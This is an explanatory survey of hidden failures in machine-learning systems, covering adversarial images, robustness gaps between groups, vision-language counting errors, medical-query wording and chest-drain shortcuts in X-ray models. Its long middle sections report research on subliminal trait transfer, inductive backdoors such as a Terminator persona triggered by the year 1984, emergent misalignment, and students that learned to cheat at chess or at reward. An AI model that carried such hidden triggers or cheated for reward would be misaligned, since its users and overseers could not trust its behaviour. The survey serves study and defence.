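A person can see what is unusual about the pictures in the cases above, but a network can also fail because of changes that people can't see. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues used a photograph that their network identified as a panda with 58% confidence. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then identified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the Goodfellow group's definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err.

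A simple calculation shows how such a small change can matter so much. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If m is the average size of the weights, the score rises by

ε · m · n

If the changes go up or down at random instead, most of them cancel out. When the weights are similar in size, the score typically moves by only about

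ε · m · √n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's pattern moves the score about 390 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly this way when the changes are very small.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks respond to such patterns because the patterns are useful for prediction. Ordinary photographs contain features that predict the correct answer well, but people cannot interpret them and a slight change can destroy them. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features.

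In their main experiment, the researchers added a faint pattern to each photograph in a training set so that a trained network would give it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classifies ordinary, unaltered photographs well. Because the labels were unrelated to the visible content of the training pictures, the new network must have learned from the faint patterns.

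If this account is right, these features raise held-out accuracy as any shortcut does, and joint balancing cannot remove them because people cannot label a pattern they cannot see. Philosophers have used adversarial examples to argue that some errors cannot be anticipated, so it matters how far the account holds.

Later papers have narrowed it in different ways:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The network's evidence would then be less alien than it seems.
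- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the features are useful in general. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.
- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use these features at all, and looks at them as blind spots of one particular set of parameters.

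Testing one trained copy of a model may not reveal a blind spot that belongs to another copy's parameters, as with the repeated training runs of D'Amour and colleagues.

### Equal accuracy, unequal distance from the boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model switches from one answer to another. A small change to an input near the boundary can change the model's answer. In *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), Nanda, Dooley and colleagues pointed out that a model can be equally accurate on two groups even though one group's inputs lie much closer to the boundary.

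In one illustration, a classifier is right about everyone in two groups, but a small change to the input could make it wrong about 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Suppose a lender uses such a model on 100 applicants from each group, and the small change is five points on a credit score. Data-entry errors of that size could reverse up to 70 correct decisions in one group and up to 30 in the other. Without these errors, the model has perfect accuracy and satisfies equalized odds. A different decision boundary could be just as accurate and leave 30% of each group vulnerable to such changes.

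Let d(x) be the distance from input x to the nearest boundary. For a group g, Nanda and colleagues calculate the share of cases that the model gets right and that lie further than τ from the boundary:

I_g(τ) = |{(x, y) in g : ŷ = y and d(x) > τ}| / |g|

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct one and |g| is the number of cases in the group. At τ = 0, the value is the group's accuracy. A standard audit compares groups only at τ = 0, but their curves may diverge as soon as τ increases. When groups differ markedly in distance, Nanda and colleagues call this "robustness bias".

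Nobody can calculate d(x), the distance from an input to the decision boundary, exactly for a deep network, so it was estimated using an upper and a lower bound. Adversarial attacks gave the upper bound, because if an attack finds an altered image that gets a different answer, the boundary can be no further away than that image. Randomized smoothing gave the lower bound. It averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input and gives a radius within which the averaged answer is very unlikely to change.

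These estimates can be checked on a simple regression model, where exact distances are available. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases (83%), and smoothing did so in 101 (67%). Individual results therefore need some caution.

Nanda and colleagues trained several networks to guess age bands from photographs of faces, a task they consider flawed. In every network, predictions tended to be less robust for faces labelled black and for people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for faces labelled Asian and for children under 15. For other groups, the result varied between networks. Robustness seems to depend on both the data and the model, so an auditor cannot work out from the data alone how robust the predictions will be for each group.

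Distance to the boundary measures how well a system withstands the worst possible small change. The earlier calculation showed that random noise of the same strength usually does much less harm, so a group near the boundary will not necessarily suffer many errors from ordinary blur or grain. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, tested commercial face-detection systems on photographs degraded in these more ordinary ways and found more errors on people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light.

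Correcting a model for fairness by equalising results between groups can reduce these margins, so that smaller changes are enough to reverse decisions about people. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compares three kinds of optimal classifier in a simplified setting and proves that the fair one has the smallest average distance from people to the decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues found that a penalty during training can reduce differences in robustness between groups, but developers have to measure those differences before they can penalise them.

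### Counting the parts of altered objects

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models use the image of a familiar object or answer from memory. They altered images to give dogs a fifth leg, add a stripe to the Adidas logo and remove stars from flags, then asked the models to count the legs, stripes and stars.

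Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the normal object. The researchers later also tested GPT-5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Altered images | Five earlier models, average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 | 4.8 |
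| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| National flags | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 |

The questions about optical illusions had yes-or-no answers and included unaltered illusions, so guessing would score about 50%. Excluding these questions, the five earlier models averaged only 11%. GPT-5's improvement came largely from the questions about chess pieces, but it was still almost as poor as the older models at counting an animal's legs.

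A model can use "dogs have four legs" as a shortcut because it is true in nearly every photograph of a dog. Backgrounds help a model recognise the object, and when Vo and colleagues removed them, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Telling the models to rely only on what they could see raised accuracy by just two percentage points.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that one small model's vision component produced. The classifier could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy, but the complete model called almost all of the five-legged animals four-legged. The researchers conclude that the model registers the extra leg but that its language component overrides the evidence. However, the five-legged images had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have used traces of the editing, as well as the leg, to tell the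 images apart.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images created for the study. Each pair shows a normal object and an altered version, such as a car with six wheels. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, with 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6% on the altered images.

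When the models miscounted the parts of an object in an altered image, 77% of their wrong answers were the usual number for that object. If the models could not count, their errors should have been more evenly spread. They gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (about two thirds of the time) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%).

These scores are much higher than the 17% from 2025, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models four answers to choose from, and some of their changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, were more obvious than one extra leg. But the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format explains little of the difference.

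The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, the extra text a model generates before it answers. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points on average. A warning that some images had unusual counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The experiments don't show how much today's strongest commercial models gain from reasoning.

Model size may have begun to help. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the usual number more often than smaller ones. But in the newer open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models mostly did better on altered images. Size still didn't guarantee better results, because both commercial models did worse than the best open ones.

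Training for the specific task has had larger effects. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts objects by pointing to each one, was right about 74% of the animals in Vo and colleagues' test, far more than GPT-5. But the benefit of such training may be limited to the kind of problem trained on. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models on artificial drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs. Their accuracy on the altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects. The models could already count animals' legs almost perfectly in a test without the misleading expectation.

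Some kinds of altered image now cause far fewer errors than others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), when GPT-5 could compare each altered image with the original, it was right for 86% of the industrial images, 40% of the medical ones and 27% of those that required counting. Without the original, its accuracy on the counting images was about 15%.

*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Google's model correctly answered all four questions about altered objects, including one about a six-legged cat. But Batra drew the objects with a few lines of code. The cat was an oval body on six straight lines, with the words "Count carefully!" underneath. Such a drawing is less likely to make the model rely on what it learned about real cats, so four correct answers are weak evidence that the problem has gone.

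### People shown the same images

People also see what they expect, especially when they are in a hurry. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers the animal pictures for a fixed time and asked them to count the legs. The table compares the volunteers' percentages with those of the five earlier models.

| Viewing time | Correct, altered animals | Correct, normal animals | Gave the usual number for altered animals |
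|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0 | 93.3 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0 | 98.8 | 17.5 |
| 1 second | 82.9 | 97.9 | 14.3 |
| 2 seconds | 93.8 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Five models | 2.1 | 100.0 | 94.1 |

People made the models' characteristic mistake about a third of the time when given a fifth of a second, but almost never when given two seconds. The models had no such time limit, and asking them to recheck their answers helped little.

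The conditions favoured the volunteers. The volunteers chose from a list of answers, while the models had to supply a number. Half of each volunteer's ten pictures showed altered animals, so most people would soon have realised that the number of legs could vary, whereas the models received each picture separately. Better information closes part of the gap, but not for every model. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered example first, its accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 25%, and to 61% with a hint that the next animal was unusual. OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 8% with the same help, and its responses sometimes disputed that the example had five legs.

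Alzahrani and colleagues gave people and models the same four options and found human accuracy of 97.5% on altered images. That figure is for the majority vote of 25 people who saw each image for a few seconds. It confirms that the altered parts are visible, but one person's accuracy could be much lower, because voting removes many individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The two-second result from Vo and colleagues is a better guide to what an individual can do, at least for animals' legs.

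People are not a neutral standard for every task. In a separate experiment on face recognition, Dooley tested untrained people, academic models and commercial systems on the same questions. All three groups did better on men and on people with lighter skin, to a similar degree. The human participants also did better on faces that resembled their own.

### Wording and sentence form

A stress test for a language model can change how a question is written but keep its facts. In medicine, a patient's typing errors or anxious tone should not normally change the treatment. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) tested models on altered patient messages, with changes that included typing errors, extra spaces and shifts in tone. These changes affected the models' treatment recommendations, which also differed by the patient's gender.

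A standard audit could miss these differences. An auditor who tests only tidy, neutral case descriptions won't see how a model treats someone who writes hurriedly or uncertainly. If one group of patients writes that way more often, its members could receive worse advice even though the model gives every group the same advice for identical wording.

Doctors may also react to tone and presentation, so a fair comparison has to include doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changes the gender, style or format of clinical case descriptions and records the treatment decisions of both language models and people. Its results add to concerns about the fairness of language models in clinics. The effects of a format change are harder to interpret than those of a typing error, because a new format can hide or play down clinical information, in which case a different decision may be reasonable.

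Confident wording can also mislead a model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) added incorrect outside opinions to medical questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o fell when the opinion sounded certain. The paper advises users to word such opinions tentatively. A patient who writes "my sister is a nurse and it's definitely a virus" might therefore get a worse answer than one who writes "my sister wonders if it's a virus". Patients can also word a question to suggest the answer they hope for. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) evaluates how sensitive language models are to this kind of framing.

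A model can learn to answer a question from its grammatical form instead of its content. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines spurious correlations between grammatical form and subject area that can cause this. For example, if training questions built like "Where is Lyon located?" nearly always ask for a country, a model could learn to name a country whenever the input has that structure.

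A tester can look for this shortcut by changing the question in two ways. If the tester keeps the grammatical pattern but replaces the words so that the question becomes nonsense, the model should stop naming a country. If the tester asks the original question in an unfamiliar form, the answer should stay the same.

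## Fine-tuning experiments: language models trained on data that looks harmless

Stress tests find failures in a finished model. A developer might try to prevent failures earlier by reading the training data and removing everything harmful. Fine-tuning experiments test how well this works. Researchers train an existing language model further on a small dataset they designed, then compare it with a control model trained on different data. In several of these experiments, every training example passes a content check, but the model still behaves badly on questions unrelated to the data.

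### Number sequences that carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of one language model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. The teacher then wrote data in a narrow format, usually sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that broke the format or referred to the trait, and fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the rest. They then asked the student about its favourite animal.

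When the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named it 12% of the time. These figures come from Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature*. Both students learned from numbers, so the difference must come from something in the numbers written by the teacher with a favourite.

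Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They also found it with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning, and showed that it can pass on misalignment, a more serious trait than a taste in animals. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want, such as by giving harmful advice. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations, such as 666. In another test, the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing harmful. The student trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning still became misaligned, while the control students did not.

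The researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to detect the hidden trait, but neither method worked reliably. Ilyas and colleagues had similarly found that a network learned from faint image patterns that people could not see.

### Why the teacher and student must start alike

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first step of the student's training. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both copies start with, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's parameters are then θ₀ + d. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If training reduces the squared difference with a small step size η, the student's first step is

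s = η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its dot product with the teacher's own change:

d · s = η · |J(x)d|²

Because a square is never negative, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs on x at all. This holds even if x has nothing to do with owls.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, as a toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows. Both parameters start at zero in the teacher and the student. The model's output on number tasks is u + 0.1v, and its preference for owls is v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 1, which also shifts its number output to 0.1. A student trained to copy this output changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, and ends with u ≈ 0.099 and v ≈ 0.0099. The student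 then matches the teacher's number output exactly but has only about 1% of the teacher's preference for owls.

If the student is instead a different model, whose number output is u − 0.1v, copying the same output of 0.1 makes v slightly negative, which reduces the student's preference for owls. Two models that start from different weights generally have different links between their number outputs and their other behaviour, so the guarantee no longer holds.

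The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps are not guaranteed to keep moving the student towards the teacher, especially once the teacher has moved far from the weights they both started with. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined these later steps in a small network that Cloud and colleagues also studied. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights but saw only random noise, and learned to copy three extra outputs of the teacher that stood for no digit.

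Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of their training steps pointed partly towards better digit recognition. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, the students copied the extra outputs just as well but their digit accuracy fell to 10%, so the small aligned parts had together produced most of their skill.

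Tests across different models mostly agree with the theorem. Cloud and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier checkpoint. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model and tested all six pairings in which teacher and student differed. Students chose owls in 7% to 29% of answers when the teacher was the same model as the student, and in about 1% to 2% when it was a different one. A Qwen student with a misaligned Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45% of the time, while the rate stayed below 1% for every student whose teacher was a different model.

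### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, which are a more usual form of training data than numbers. The teachers were versions of GPT-4.1 nano that each favoured a particular animal, and they paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second language model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on paraphrases from the teacher that favoured dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The differences for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the difference for owls could have been due to chance.

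The teachers then paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal. The student's preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students of a neutral teacher, trained on the same insults, chose dolphins about as often as before (34%, compared with 32%). The insults therefore seem to have had little effect on the model's preferences, so the rise is only weak evidence that the hidden signal overpowered the text. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people did not systematically check whether the paraphrases were faithful.

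A study by Draganov and colleagues did find transfer between different base models through ordinary text. Some associations with the trait had survived the study's filtering, so a careful inspection might have found them. Other researchers have shown that deliberately poisoned data can survive filtering.

### What can transfer, and when

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behaviour in some direction, such as towards cats. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one. Resetting the student's activity along this vector's direction removed more than half of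 the acquired behaviour. Across 16 animals, when steering could not make a model prefer an animal, that preference generally did not pass from teacher to student either. The proposal also fits the failures of transfer between different models, since they represent the same animal by different vectors.

The effect is fragile in open models. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and also when the LoRA addition was too small or too large. The transfer also depended on context. One student model chose wolves 50% of the time with the standing instructions it had seen in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Blank and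 colleagues also observed subliminal learning in language models only with LoRA.

This result narrows the finding but does not refute it, because the digit classifiers learned their skill without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues saw their most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses, but Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is common in such services.

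Skills and behaviors can transfer as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it was trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The teacher's own accuracy was 95%. Another student trained on number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of chess games, compared with 11% for the original model.

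A third result is closer to the failures on particular feature configurations described earlier. The teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. An auditor who tested only men's names would have missed this behavior. Dubiński and colleagues treat these results as proof that such transfer is possible. They also found that its strength depended heavily on how they trained the student.

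### Old bird names and nineteenth-century answers

Readers can't interpret the patterns behind subliminal learning, but even data they fully understand can have effects they don't foresee. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with nineteenth-century names that are no longer used. The model then gave nineteenth-century answers on other subjects, describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and putting the number of American states at 38.

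Another dataset contained 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and didn't identify him on its own, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have been right to approve them all. Together the facts pointed to Hitler, and the model trained on them adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

The same team also produced what they call inductive backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Usually the training data contains both the trigger and the behaviour, but in this experiment it contained neither. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the Terminator's murderous goals from that film instead. Tests of the behaviour in the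 training data would not have revealed this.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H about what kind of speaker the assistant is,

P(H | data) ∝ P(data | H) · P(H)

A modern speaker fits the data very poorly, since even one who used an archaic name half the time would have about a 1 in 4 × 10⁶² chance of producing 208 in a row. A nineteenth-century speaker fits well, and so does a modern speaker who uses old-fashioned language only when naming birds. As with a spurious correlation, the fine-tuning data cannot distinguish between these two hypotheses, so the choice depends on the model's prior, P(H). The researchers suggest that the prior favours the nineteenth-century speaker because GPT-4.1's original training included many texts by such speakers and presumably none by modern speakers who are old-fashioned only about birds.

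They describe this explanation as post hoc, which is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset. They offer no general theory for making such predictions and think one may be hard to find. The outcome can also depend on chance. In another of their backdoor experiments, the unexpected generalisation appeared with some random seeds but not others. Liu and colleagues cite later work that found these effects brittle across settings.

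### When the flaw is visible

Emergent misalignment is a related and better-known result, but its training data would not pass a competent review. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not to mention them. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave harmful answers, such as praise of dictators. A security expert could have rejected the code but would have had little reason to expect these answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

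The control experiments suggest that the model responds to what the code implies about its author. When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. In a later test on a model without prior training as an assistant, 58% of answers were misaligned when the training data attributed the insecure code to an "assistant", compared with 6% when the data attributed it to a second user.

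Nadaf looked for this implied author in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He compared the model's internal activity on identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and extracted the directions in which the activity differed. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the model already contained something like a reckless persona. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment does not show that blocking can prevent the broader misalignment while still letting the model learn what it is trained on. The security-course control also did not work as it had in GPT-4o, since misaligned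 answers were at least as common after training on the educational version of the code.

Other explanations remain possible. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues note that some researchers emphasise personas, others the intent behind the data, and others the training process, and that each explanation is based on different models and data. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and scored the increase in eight kinds of bad behaviour, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its result.

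The study also found that a single misalignment rate can miss harmful changes in behavior. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of this effect disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

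### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most defences require developers to know in advance which trait to prevent, in which case they could simply test for it. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalised a model during training for moving towards a known trait. This cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task.

In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, proposed a method called STIFLE that does without this knowledge. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, it should change every copy by about the same amount, whereas the skills that the copies acquire should vary with the task. Suppose the changes from three datasets look like this:

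| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait direction | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill direction | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.00 | 0.83 |

The average change consists mostly of skill. Dividing by the variance makes the consistent direction stand out. With many parameters, the calculation becomes

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes. Egan and colleagues prove that û lies close to the trait if the trait varies much less between datasets than any skill does, and varies independently of the skills.

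The researchers tested the method on a Qwen model with ten tasks and several favourite animals. Each time, they used nine tasks to find the direction and the tenth to check it. Removing the direction suppressed the preference without harming performance on the task. To identify the trait, they amplified the direction until the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

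These results are promising, but the test was easy because every teacher had a simple preference that came from the same instruction on every task, which is close to what the method assumes. The experiments used one model and one form of LoRA, and did not include a harmful trait. The calculation also returns a direction whether or not a hidden trait exists, so someone still has to interpret it.

Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less dangerous because the student model will not show it reliably. This is less reassuring for failures that occur only under particular conditions. For example, most tests would miss the trait if a student model spoke French only after a woman's name. The researchers leave such conditional traits to future work.

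### From small datasets to ordinary training

The datasets in these experiments are small and unusually uniform. A typical student in the number experiments is trained on 10,000 examples from one teacher, all influenced by the same trait. Ordinary training mixes many sources and tasks, and nobody knows how often it contains such a consistent signal.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's earlier training, so a harmful or harmless result in one model may not hold in another. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), fine-tuning on one task can cause later training on another to generalise more broadly. A reviewer who has only the dataset therefore lacks some of the information needed to predict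 its effect.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that a trait rarely grew stronger over repeated rounds of fine-tuning in which each model learned from the previous one. When it did, changing the random seed usually removed the growth, although growth was more consistent when the models learned from synthetic documents.

Some evidence comes from more ordinary training. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning after a model learned to earn rewards by cheating. The flaw was again visible in the behaviour that training rewarded, so this case supports the concern about emergent misalignment more than the concern about harmless-looking data.

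The closest everyday case to subliminal learning is a company fine-tuning a model on text from another version of the same model. This is common practice, and it meets the condition of shared starting weights, unlike training a new model from random weights. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model wrote each piece of training data and test the model that wrote it directly for unwanted traits.

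## Studies of medical systems: failures hidden by the average

In retrospective studies, researchers run a trained model on X-rays of past patients and compare its predictions with the doctors' diagnoses. These are real patients, with the combinations of features that occur in practice. But the researchers don't control which features occur together, so when a model does worse on one kind of patient, it may have relied on a shortcut, the images may be harder to read, or the labels may be wrong.

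### Hidden stratification

The label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups like these within one labelled class. A model may perform very differently from one subgroup to another. They expected models to perform poorly on subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or hard to see, or that a spurious correlation separates from the rest of the class.

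"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to look for subgroups on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them in the test set, which is slow and misses any subgroup the expert does not think of. In error auditing, someone looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, but may miss a rare one. In algorithmic measurement, software clusters cases that the network represents similarly, and a person examines the clusters with many errors.

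They used schema completion on a model for detecting hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detected, was 0.981 across 643 fractures, but 0.900 for the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 for 81 fractures of the neck of the thigh bone. These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, although subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total. The 0.900 is imprecise because it is based on so few cases, but its difference from the overall figure was statistically significant.

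Error auditing revealed the problem with chest drains. The model was trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed its mistakes, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

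Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. Weighted 80 to 20, the two AUCs average 0.91, not the reported 0.87, so the figures are slightly inconsistent if both subgroups were compared with the same negative cases. The gap between the two AUCs is wide whatever the exact share was.

### How a chest drain becomes a shortcut

Doctors who find a collapsed lung often insert a drain and take follow-up X-rays. These images may still show the collapse, in which case they enter the dataset as positive examples. Software usually takes the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, and nobody labels the drain.

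The correlation this produces can be very strong. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used 4,758 X-rays from another public collection, half of them with a collapsed lung:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,753 | 626 |
| No collapsed lung | 266 | 2,113 |

The rule "a tube means a collapsed lung" is right for 81% of these images. A tube is usually a distinct line, while a small collapse may appear only as a faint edge inside the chest. Early in training, a network can therefore reduce its loss quickly by raising its score whenever it detects a tube. Once it gives most positive images a high score, those images contribute little to the loss, and the network needs the faint edge mainly for the quarter of positive images without a tube.

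The shortcut also works on held-out images, but in clinical use the model may give a low score to a patient who arrives with a newly collapsed lung and no drain. It may also raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain.

### Whether the drain itself causes the gap

*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence against the possibility that images without a drain are harder to read because doctors leave small collapses undrained. The researchers tested algorithms on 677 X-rays from Munich that each showed a collapse of one lung. The collapse was under a centimetre wide in 40% of the images with a drain and 41% of those without, and the larger sizes were also similarly distributed. Yet one algorithm had an AUC of 0.767 for images with drains and 0.601 for those without. Performance was worst when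 the collapsed lungs had no drains and the comparison images did. In some of these comparisons, older algorithms could not distinguish the collapsed lungs from the comparison images at all.

Li and colleagues also trained models to outline small collapses, and scored the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.308 on images without a tube and 0.248 on images with one. Collapses with a tube were no easier to outline, which is further evidence that better visibility doesn't explain why models detected them more often.

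Rueckel and colleagues reduced the problem by training an algorithm on images in which people had traced the edge of the collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without, a gap of 6 points, compared with 17 for the earlier algorithm. The new algorithm was also trained on images from more hospitals, which may account for part of the improvement. The team included employees of Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment.

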